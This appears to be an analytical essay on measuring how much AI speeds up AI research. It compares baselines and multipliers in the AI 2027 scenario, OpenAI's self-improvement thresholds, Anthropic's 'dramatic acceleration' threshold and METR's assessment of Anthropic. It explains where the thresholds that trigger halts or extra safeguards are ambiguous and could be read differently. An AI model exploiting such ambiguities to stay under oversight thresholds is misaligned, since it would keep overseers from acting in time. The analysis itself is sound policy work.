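To estimate the multiplier at the time of writing, the authors asked four frontier AI researchers in late 2024 for the current multiplier on algorithmic progress, compared with having no AI from after 2022. The median answer was 1.15. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, later listed five answers received between November 2024 and March 2025: 1.05 to 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. The median of those is 1.2, and the lowest came from someone who had left frontier research. Lifland suspected that the answers were too high. At least two respondents seemed to have missed the difference between speeding up labor and speeding up progress.

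A side panel on the scenario's website gave lower figures: 1.05 for December 2024, 1.13 for April 2025, 1.21 for August and 1.30 for December. One reason was its later cutoff. The survey excluded AI released after 2022, but the panel excluded only AI released after 2023, so its imaginary comparison team could use GPT-4. The authors' models of AI timelines and takeoff allowed AI from 2024 as well. Lifland called the inconsistency confusing.

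The cutoff can't explain much of the gap between the survey and the panel. If it explained the whole gap, the AI released in 2023 would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.14, and everything released in 2024 by a factor of only 1.05. But Lifland thought the AI of 2023 had not been especially useful. He attributed the rest of the gap to the authors' own views and to their belief that researchers overestimate the effect of faster labor on progress.

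A commenter asked Lifland why the baseline was not research without AI, especially if the early tools were nearly useless. He replied that research without AI was longer ago and so harder to compare with, and that people thinking about future speedups find it easiest to start from something close to the present. A recent baseline was also slightly more convenient for modeling, because a modeler can multiply the current pace of progress by a figure that is close to 1 today. With a no-AI baseline, the modeler would first have to remove AI's existing contribution from the current pace.

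The commenter was not satisfied, because the panel introduced its figures with the words "AI provides the following speedups" and the commenter had taken them as comparisons with no AI. The commenter argued that most readers would probably do the same and would underestimate how much AI was speeding up progress, and proposed adding "from a baseline of 2022/3 AI". Lifland was unsure, because the addition would make the panel more complicated and he doubted that many people were confused in a way that mattered.

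The choice of baseline matters more when the multiplier is small. Suppose the AI of 2023 sped up progress by a factor of 1.05. The panel's 1.05 for December 2024 would then correspond to about 1.10 against no AI, and a reader who overlooked the cutoff would miss half of the speedup. The same correction would raise the superhuman researcher's multiplier from 25 to about 26, a trivial change compared with an interval of 2.3 to 380 years. The commenter was therefore right about the panel's early figures, and clarifying them would have taken only a few extra words.

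The different cutoffs also affected the discussion. Lifland agreed that a repeat of the survey might well give a median of about 1.33, and the commenter pointed out that this would put the real world about seven months ahead of the panel, which listed 1.30 for December 2025. But the survey's figure would have been relative to the AI of 2022, and the panel's was relative to the AI of 2023. If the AI of 2023 sped up research by a factor of 1.05 relative to the AI of 2022, then 1.33 on the survey's scale is about 1.27 on the panel's. Interpolating the panel's figures gives 1.27 in October, which reduces the apparent lead by a month or two.

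### OpenAI's reference year

Confusing two base years in a forecast throws it off by a month or two, but the base year in a safety rule can determine whether a company has to stop work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Its two thresholds for "AI self-improvement", meaning AI's ability to accelerate AI research, both refer to 2024.

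A model reaches the lower threshold, called High, if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model reaches the upper threshold, called Critical, if it is a superhuman research scientist. It also reaches Critical if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. In either case, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

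The High threshold has a fixed-date baseline, since it is defined by what the model adds to researchers as they were equipped in 2024. The speed test for Critical compares the current pace with the actual pace of 2024, so it has a historical-pace baseline and a multiplier of 5. OpenAI's example of the faster time is four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

Fixing the baseline year prevents small annual improvements from adding up to a large speedup without ever reaching the High threshold. Suppose the assistant that defines the threshold would make a researcher 1.5 times as productive, and each year's AI makes researchers 1.3 times as productive as the previous year's did. Measured against 2024's tools, the multiplier is 1.3 in 2025 and about 1.7 in 2026, so AI crosses the threshold in 2026. If the baseline is always the previous year's tools, the multiplier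 stays at 1.3 and no model ever reaches the threshold, even after ten years, when productivity would have risen almost 14-fold.

For the same reason, the model that reaches the threshold may have added little itself. In this example, the 2025 and 2026 models add the same yearly gain, but only the 2026 model reaches High. A manager deciding whether to buy the 2026 model would want to know that yearly gain, but a safety team needs to know the total gain.

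For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI chose an earlier baseline of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. To reach High in this category, a model must give novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from 2021 tools, which is close to a no-AI baseline. Measuring against 2024 leaves out whatever help OpenAI's researchers already had from AI by then, though that help was probably modest, judging by the AI 2027 survey.

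Using 2024 as the reference year leaves some ambiguity about the baseline. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so its researchers had better tools in December than in January. The framework does not specify a month, or explain how to treat researchers who joined after 2024 and have no baseline of their own from that year.

For the Critical threshold, the undefined unit of progress is a bigger problem than the choice of year. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to equate progress across releases, or specified how long "several months" is. Fixing the baseline at 2024 doesn't help much if nobody can agree on when the next generation has arrived. The essay proposes that OpenAI halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. The time horizon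 is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This limit needs no reference year because it applies to what the AI can do by itself, but it would not show how much faster research was going.

As of early December 2026, the 2024 reference year still appears to be in force. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was now building. In its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises that the framework will "evolve" but does not mention the self-improvement thresholds or their reference year. In the meantime, OpenAI has kept using the existing levels. Before releasing its Astra model, it assessed the model against a Critical cybersecurity threshold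 that closely follows the 2025 text.

In November the company applied the self-improvement levels too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to reach High for self-improvement, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol falls short. If the 2025 definition still applies, the rating describes how much Astra adds to the researchers of 2024, so it can't be turned into a rolling multiplier, which would compare Astra with the tools of 2025.

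If OpenAI moves the reference year, it will also have to change the multiplier to keep the Critical threshold where it is. Suppose progress in 2026 is twice as fast as in 2024, so that a generation takes 10 weeks instead of 20. Changing the reference year from 2024 to 2026 while keeping a multiplier of 5 would lower the threshold from four weeks per generation to two, letting AI research go twice as fast before OpenAI had to stop. A multiplier of 2.5 would keep the threshold at four weeks.

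## The case for comparing with the pace of progress that would otherwise have happened

The main argument for using a pace of progress as the baseline is that it measures results. The no-AI and earlier-tools baselines mostly measure saved effort, which can do little to speed up progress. If a laboratory's staff write eight times as much code but its models improve no faster, a feedback loop in AI research is no closer. OpenAI's speed test for the Critical threshold, for example, depends only on how soon the next generation of models arrives.

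The comparison also counts AI's help inside the training process, which Greenblatt's definition had to leave out. If AI-written practice problems improve the next model, its scores rise regardless of who would otherwise have written the problems.

The data are also easier to get. AI companies test every model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, so a record of past progress already exists. No one has to give up AI for a day or remember working without it, and outsiders can repeat the calculation for released models.

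However, the record shows how fast models improved but not why. It also lags, because the help researchers get from an AI in January affects the scores only once they finish the models they are building with it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, uses this comparison in a safety threshold. Anthropic's models would reach the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if they caused "dramatic acceleration", which can happen while people still do much of the work.

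Dramatic acceleration requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect, and also at double the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, rather than more staff, more compute or better general productivity, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

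The higher of the two rates sets the bar. If *P* is the current pace, *H* the fastest earlier pace and *E* the pace Anthropic would expect, the condition is

*P* ≥ 2 × max(*H*, *E*)

If progress was due to slow down anyway, the expected pace *E* is below the historical pace *H*, and *H* is the baseline. If a new training method was about to speed up the whole field, *E* is above *H*, and Anthropic has to beat *E*.

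In April 2026, after readers commented on the wording, Anthropic clarified that its policy defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, training compute grows 3-fold in a baseline year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Two such years multiply to 81, so a doubled pace means roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year. If compute still grows only 3-fold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of their usual gains. Doubling overall progress in this example therefore means tripling software progress. The policy also distinguishes a doubled pace from doubled researcher productivity.

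OpenAI's Critical threshold calls for a halt. Anthropic's planned measures for its own threshold include keeping logs of all critical AI development work, using AI to search those logs for threats, and pursuing ambitious security research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the current pace from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

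METR called this access "unprecedented" in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It included Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and its forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The hidden evidence may not be decisive, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it.

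The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI created to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's AECI scores had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Current pace ÷ pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |
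|---|---|
| Overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in the last year as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace. The confidence interval accounts for scatter in the scores, while the range of 1.1 to 2.9 reflects decisions that an analyst must make before fitting a line.

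One such decision is which models to include. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks that when only public models were included, it was reasonable to argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump in capability and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

A one-time jump and a faster pace can look alike over a short period. A commenter on the forum LessWrong puts the trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). If that is the recent trend, a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. Suppose the old pace never changed, but one unusually large model added 14 points at once. The year's total would be 29 points, so the pace would seem to have nearly doubled, but the next year would bring only 15 points.

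The commenter accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone. But a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. That is still a speedup, though a smaller one than the main estimate implies.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, in which case including those models would make Anthropic's acceleration harder to see.

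All these figures are for well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks test. Lorica notes that it is unclear how far they apply to more complex work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. The reasoning behind the 80% is in the redacted material, according to Cotra, so readers have to take the estimate largely on trust.

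### Whether Anthropic had already reached its threshold

METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report at the same time. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further gains.

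The private version put the speedup closer to the threshold of 2, with a central estimate just below it, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as about two than as less than two.

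METR's suggestion is right because these estimates are so uncertain. METR's own later estimate has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's statement accurately reported its central estimate, but it suggested a margin that the company did not have.

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. They disagreed about whether those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR considered plausible. METR had raised a related point in May, when it criticized Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

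Cotra went further and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report.

The August report and METR's November assessment arrive at a multiplier of about 2, but with different baselines. Anthropic compared its pace with what the pace would be without AI, while METR compared it with the company's earlier pace. The two results are equivalent only if Anthropic without AI would still be progressing at its earlier pace.

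### Separating AI's effect from everything else

Let *P* be the current pace, *H* the historical pace, and *N* the pace there would be now without AI's help. Then

*P* ÷ *H* = (*P* ÷ *N*) × (*N* ÷ *H*)

The left side is the observed acceleration. The first factor on the right is the AI-attributable acceleration, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. The equation is always true because *N* cancels, so the only difficulty is estimating *N*.

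For an observed acceleration of 2, the possibilities include these:

| Pace now without AI ÷ historical pace | AI-attributable acceleration |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.67 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 |

If progress without AI would have slowed to 0.8 times its old rate, AI's factor is 2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.5, because AI also offset the slowdown. If progress would have sped up to 1.2 times the old rate, AI's factor is only 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. In the last row, the pace would have doubled without AI, so AI contributed nothing.

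Cotra argues that a slowdown is likely because researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. In the past, growth in staff and compute offset this and kept progress steady. Once AI speeds up research, the company uses up the easy improvements faster while its human workforce keeps growing at about the old rate. If it then lost its AI, its staff would face harder problems than they would have reached by then at the old pace.

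Progress may also have sped up without AI's help, because a company hired faster or bought more chips, or because the field found a productive new method. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the recent acceleration came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning (RL), which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. This would raise *N* above *H*, though Davidson thinks the effect is small if AI's help explains most of the acceleration.

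The identity also shows why a steady pace is weak evidence about AI's contribution. Suppose AI's factor rises from 2 to 2.5 in a year, while the pace without AI falls from 1.0 to 0.8 of the historical rate. The observed acceleration is 2 in both years. Someone who looked only at the capability scores would conclude that AI's help had stopped growing, even though the company had come to depend on it more.

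*N* could describe either of two cases. In the first, Anthropic loses AI today, and its staff must work on today's hard problems without it. In the second, AI never helped them, and they are still working on the easier problems of perhaps a year ago. If improvements get harder to find, progress is faster in the second case. The gap between the two grows with every month of AI-assisted research, so an analyst should say which case *N* describes.

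### A trend that was due to slow down

For example, the expected trend in OpenAI's recent pretraining progress may have been well below the historical one. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

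*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss, measured as log-perplexity. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year.

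Standard scaling laws imply that the fall in loss should have been getting slower. In a simple form, they relate loss to training compute *T* by

loss = *L*₀ + *k* × *T*^(−*α*)

where *L*₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and *k* and *α* are positive constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the drop gets smaller each time.

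Suppose, for illustration, that this part starts at 0.30 and shrinks by 10% a year. It falls by 0.030 in the first year, 0.027 in the second and about 0.020 in the fifth. The fifth year's expected drop is about 0.76 times the average of the previous four. If the same ratio held for OpenAI, the new pace would be 7.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 9.3 times what the old trend predicted, so a baseline that continued the historical pace would understate the break.

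The larger figure does not isolate AI's contribution, because other things may also have departed from the old trend. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong commenter proposes an ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. The company could then make several further gains in quick succession by training larger models on compute it had not been able to use before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. The commenter does not insist on this explanation, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out.

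Delayed research alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Nine months at the new rate would lower log-perplexity by about 0.117, which would take more than five years at the old rate. Two years of stored-up research at the old rate would account for 0.044, or a little over a third. But the old rate includes the years when pretraining was stuck, so a more typical two years might have contributed more, and the unused compute would add to that. The explanation is therefore plausible but incomplete. In terms of the identity, OpenAI's *N* for 2026 could be well above *H*, even though a scaling law would put it below.

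The choice of measure also matters. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. He cautioned that pretraining loss does not reflect the later RL stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted that OpenAI's loss data break from the earlier trend but that two general capability indices, including the ECI, do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

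So a baseline that measures results still requires someone to decide which results count. Anyone who quoted the factor of 7 as OpenAI's research speedup would be treating better prediction of code as a better model.

### Which past to compare with

The choice of years for the reference period can change the multiplier as much as the choice of measure. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that progress on METR's time-horizon measure sped up by 40% in October of that year. The acceleration roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and heavier use of RL. But one of four metrics in a separate Epoch AI analysis showed no acceleration. That metric came from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

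Suppose a developer's progress followed the pattern of the best ECI scores, running at 1 unit a year before April 2024 and 1.9 units a year after, and has now reached 3.8 units a year. Progress is now 2 times as fast as in the faster period and 3.8 times as fast as in the slower one. Compared with the average over four years, two from each period, it is about 2.6 times as fast. All three figures are correct, and someone reporting that "progress has sped up" could cite any of them.

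Anthropic's rule requires the baseline to be the fastest rate of progress sustained over an extended period, so neither Anthropic nor a critic can choose a slow period to make the company's acceleration look larger. But the fastest period tends to be a recent one, when AI was already helping with research. Anthropic tries to exclude such help by requiring that the period have no "significant" AI contributions, but it doesn't say how much is significant.

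METR's reference period, which runs to October 2025, probably includes some speedup from AI. The side panel of AI 2027 put that speedup at 1.05 in December 2024 and 1.21 in August 2025, relative to the AI of 2023. On those figures, the average over METR's period would be around 1.1. If only AI's help had changed since that period, Anthropic's pace without AI would be 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.91 of the historical pace. An observed acceleration of 2 would then mean AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 2.2.

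Starting the reference period earlier would remove most of this help but would include the slower progress from before reasoning models. The analyst would then have to estimate how much the new training methods had contributed, and would lose the simple comparison that made the historical pace attractive.

The baseline also depends on which company's past progress is used. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responds to METR's assessment by arguing that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025, when it sped up by about the same factor of 2. Its trend was roughly straight before and after that change, so each company sped up once. The writer asks why Anthropic's acceleration should not be the same gain from large-scale RL, arriving later than at OpenAI.

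Suppose OpenAI's pace rose from 1 to 2 in 2024 and Anthropic's rose from 1.1 to 2.2 in late 2025. Anthropic would then be moving twice as fast as it used to, but only 1.1 times as fast as OpenAI already was. This could help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, though METR does not offer this explanation itself. Anthropic's threshold is also ambiguous, because it refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" and doesn't specify whether the fastest earlier rate must be Anthropic's own.

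The objection is strongest for the start of the acceleration, when METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed. It is weaker for the current pace, which METR attributes mainly to AI, based on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. Later scores might help to distinguish help from AI from a one-time gain from RL. If Anthropic's progress keeps accelerating, a one-time gain becomes a poor explanation. A steady doubled pace would fit either a one-time gain or growing help from AI that only just offsets the increasing difficulty of research.

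### Converting "80% due to AI" into a multiplier

We can't calculate a multiplier from METR's two central figures, an acceleration of 2 and an AI share of about 80%, until we decide what the 80% is a share of.

One method adds AI's share of the extra progress to the historical pace. An acceleration of 2 raises the pace from 1 to 2, and AI is responsible for 0.8 of the increase, so this method gives 1.8. That is how fast Anthropic would be moving if only AI had changed. But the remaining 0.2 came from other causes, so the pace without AI would be 1.2, and the AI-attributable acceleration is 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. This is how much faster Anthropic moves now than it would without AI, which is the quantity in the identity.

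Another method divides up the logarithm of the acceleration, which suits causes that multiply each other's effects. AI's factor is then 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and the factor for everything else is 2^0.2, or about 1.15. These multiply to exactly 2, whereas the additive figures, 1.8 and 1.2, multiply to 2.16.

| Method | Starting from 2 | Starting from 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI's share to the historical pace | 1.80 | 1.72 |
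| Divide the current pace by the pace without AI, using additive shares | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| Use logarithmic shares | 1.74 | 1.67 |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and based new forecasts on that number. They could have reached 1.7 by applying the logarithmic method to an acceleration of 2, by dividing that acceleration by 1.2, or by starting from the AECI estimate of 1.9 and adding AI's share to the historical pace. The rounded figure rules out the simple sum of 1.8 but does not show which of these calculations they used.

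The choice of method matters less than the uncertainty in its inputs. With shares measured logarithmically and AI's share held at 80%, accelerations of 1.3 and 3, neither of which would surprise METR, give AI factors of about 1.2 and 2.4. If AI's share of a twofold acceleration were only 50%, its factor would be 1.4.

The conversion does matter for Anthropic's threshold. METR's estimate of about 2 roughly meets the condition of doubling the fastest earlier rate, but the policy also requires double "the rate we'd expect". If this means the rate expected without AI's help, that rate is 1.15 times the historical pace when calculated with logarithmic shares, and Anthropic would have to reach about 2.3 times its historical pace to cross the threshold. Under that reading, though, the separate condition about causes would add almost nothing, because a pace twice as fast as it would be without AI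 is already attributable to AI. Anthropic may instead mean an ordinary forecast of progress, and the policy does not specify what such a forecast should assume about AI.

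## Whether compute is held fixed

To estimate how fast Anthropic's research would progress without AI, we have to decide how many chips to assume it would have for research. If the company lost AI's help with research tomorrow, it would still have the same chips. If it had never had that help, it might have set aside fewer chips for research, because its researchers would have had fewer experiments ready to run.

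A baseline that removes AI but keeps today's research compute gives AI's *direct effect*. One that removes AI and lets the company choose its research compute again gives AI's *total effect*, which includes any compute the company added because AI made it worth having. One that uses an earlier year's research compute also counts all growth in compute since then, whatever caused it.

Each comparison removes AI only from the company's own research. The company still sells its models and buys chips with the income. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, in which higher economic output finances more compute and data. Customers would pay for a useful model even if the company's researchers never used it, so chips bought with that income are not in themselves a result of AI's help with research.

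### From faster staff to faster progress

The direct effect depends on how labor and compute combine to produce better methods. Greenblatt proposed a formula in an appendix to the Redwood Research essay:

pace of software progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here "labor" is serial labor acceleration, "compute" is research compute, and all three quantities equal 1 in the comparison case. Economists call this formula a Cobb-Douglas production function. The exponents add up to 1, so if staff worked 3 times as fast and had 3 times the compute, software would improve 3 times as fast. The formula gives the pace at one moment and doesn't account for the possibility that later improvements may be harder to find.

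The direct effect holds the compute multiplier at 1. If AI makes staff 4 times as fast, software progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Software supplies two-thirds of overall progress, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast.

The same calculation gives the labor acceleration needed to reach a target speedup. If training compute grows as usual, doubling overall progress requires software progress to be 2.5 times as fast, because ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. That requires a labor acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. Doubling software progress alone requires 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Two people who say that AI must "double progress" could therefore mean quite different labor accelerations.

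Greenblatt was unsure of the exponents, and thought that 0.3 or 0.7 for labor was also somewhat plausible.

| Exponent on labor | Software progress at 4 times the labor | Overall progress at 4 times the labor | Labor needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

If the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April was a serial labor acceleration, it would already have been enough to double overall progress with an exponent of 0.7. With an exponent of 0.3, it would have sped progress up by only about a third. The last column is especially sensitive to the exponent, since halving it squares the labor required.

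### If chips are the bottleneck

In Greenblatt's formula, enough labor can always make up for a shortage of chips. The opposite extreme is a hard bottleneck, in which progress depends only on whichever input is scarcer. If every chip is busy and good ideas are already queued, staff who work 4 times as fast only lengthen the queue, and the direct effect is a multiplier of 1, meaning no speedup.

Between these extremes, labor and compute can be *complements*, meaning that each is worth much more when there is plenty of the other. One such formula is

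pace of software progress = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labor + 0.45 ÷ compute)

With 4 times the labor and the same compute, this gives 1.7 instead of 2.15. However fast the staff become, the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2. Doubling overall progress requires 2.5, so faster staff could not achieve it without more research compute.

The two formulas give nearly the same results while AI's effect is small. If labor increases by 10%, both give about 5% more software progress. A company could fit either formula to its experience in 2024, but the two would give very different forecasts for a time when staff are 10 times as fast. Greenblatt favored Cobb-Douglas, but trusted it only for increases of less than about 30-fold in labor or compute.

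Some researchers have directly estimated the effect of a much larger increase in cognitive labor. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, had joined the company. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies. This would multiply the company's cognitive labor by 900, yet the researchers guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast. Most said the main constraint would be the time needed to run experiments, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments.

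If only the 30-fold thinking speed counts as serial acceleration, Greenblatt's formula gives about 4.7 for overall progress, well within the researchers' range. Counting all 900-fold of the labor would give about 28, but that is an unfair test because 30 copies are worth less than one person working 30 times as fast. The complements formula can't exceed about 1.8, slightly below the lowest guess. The interviews therefore give some support to Greenblatt's formula, but they record five people's rough guesses about an imaginary company.

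Abundant labor could also make better use of the chips. Some interviewees thought AI could avoid badly designed experiments, end failing ones early, or test more ideas at small scale. Others expected little improvement, since people are already good at choosing experiments and noisy results limit how much better anyone can be. Small experiments can also mislead, because some methods work only in large models.

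*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has since measured how well AI chooses experiments. On eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached scores comparable to the best human attempts with less than half the compute, a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

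If a company gained as much from better choices across all its research, the effect would be like multiplying its research compute by 2.3. In Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up software progress by a factor of 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45, with no new chips. The benchmark probably overstates AI's ability in one respect, because its tasks give quick feedback that is easy to check. But it suggests that a fixed number of chips is not a hard limit on research.

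This gain belongs in the direct effect because the stock of chips stays the same, but it could be counted twice. If staff already included better experiments when they judged how useful AI was to them, their labor acceleration covers the gain, and multiplying by another 1.45 would overstate AI's contribution.

### How much labor a doubling takes

In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40, ten times the gain of 4 its staff reported. This seems to imply a much weaker link between labor and progress than Greenblatt's formula, in which a gain of 40 makes overall progress about 5.4 times as fast.

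The exponent on labor would have to be about 0.25 for a labor acceleration of 40 to only double overall progress, assuming two-thirds of progress still comes from software. That is slightly below the lowest value Greenblatt considered somewhat plausible. As Greenblatt understood it, the AI Futures Project's model required an acceleration of about 8.

Anthropic may have used a formula in which chips matter more. Or it may have meant that progress would double by the time its survey result reached 40, because it thought the survey measured people's impressions more than serial labor acceleration. Greenblatt accepted that this second reading would be reasonable, but wanted Anthropic to say so. Without an explanation of the method, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic disagreed about how research works or about what its survey measured.

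Cotra made a similar calculation in November, starting from the observed acceleration. Cotra estimated that software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for better software alone to double overall progress, then widened the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. If labor and compute matter equally, each has an exponent of 0.5, so the labor acceleration is the square of the software acceleration, or 4 to 9.

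That is enough to start a doubling but not to sustain it, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose each year's worth of software progress at the old pace makes further improvements 20% harder to find, and that the usual growth in staff and compute had been making up for this. After eight months at 2.5 times the old pace, a company has made 20 months' worth of progress, a year more than it otherwise would have, so it needs 20% more research effort to keep the same pace. With an exponent of 0.5, labor must rise by a further factor of 1.2², from 6.25 to 9.

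The 20% is invented, but Cotra used similar reasoning to suggest that Anthropic's labor acceleration might have to be about 10 by November. That 10 is the labor acceleration itself, whereas Anthropic's "order of magnitude" multiplies a gain that was already 4.

Cotra noted that 10 is surprisingly close to the speedup of about 12 that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting. The match only modestly supports either figure, because Cotra called the estimate very uncertain and self-reports of this kind have been badly wrong before. If AI caused a speedup of only 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project took from METR's work, then the initial labor acceleration would have to be about 3.7 under Greenblatt's formula.

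Even so, the events of 2026 count against the claim that doubling progress requires a speedup of 40. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while its staff were reporting a speedup of 12. If a doubling did require 40, much of the acceleration would have to have come from something other than faster staff.

### Letting the company choose its compute again

Growth in research compute could also explain part of the acceleration. Cotra's calculation assumes that compute grew no faster than before. In late November, Tadepalli (2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*) argued that this is unlikely. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute. When Tadepalli accounts for faster compute growth, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half.

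Greenblatt's formula shows why the incentive is so strong. The value of one more unit of research compute, measured in extra software progress, is

0.45 × (labor ÷ compute)^0.55

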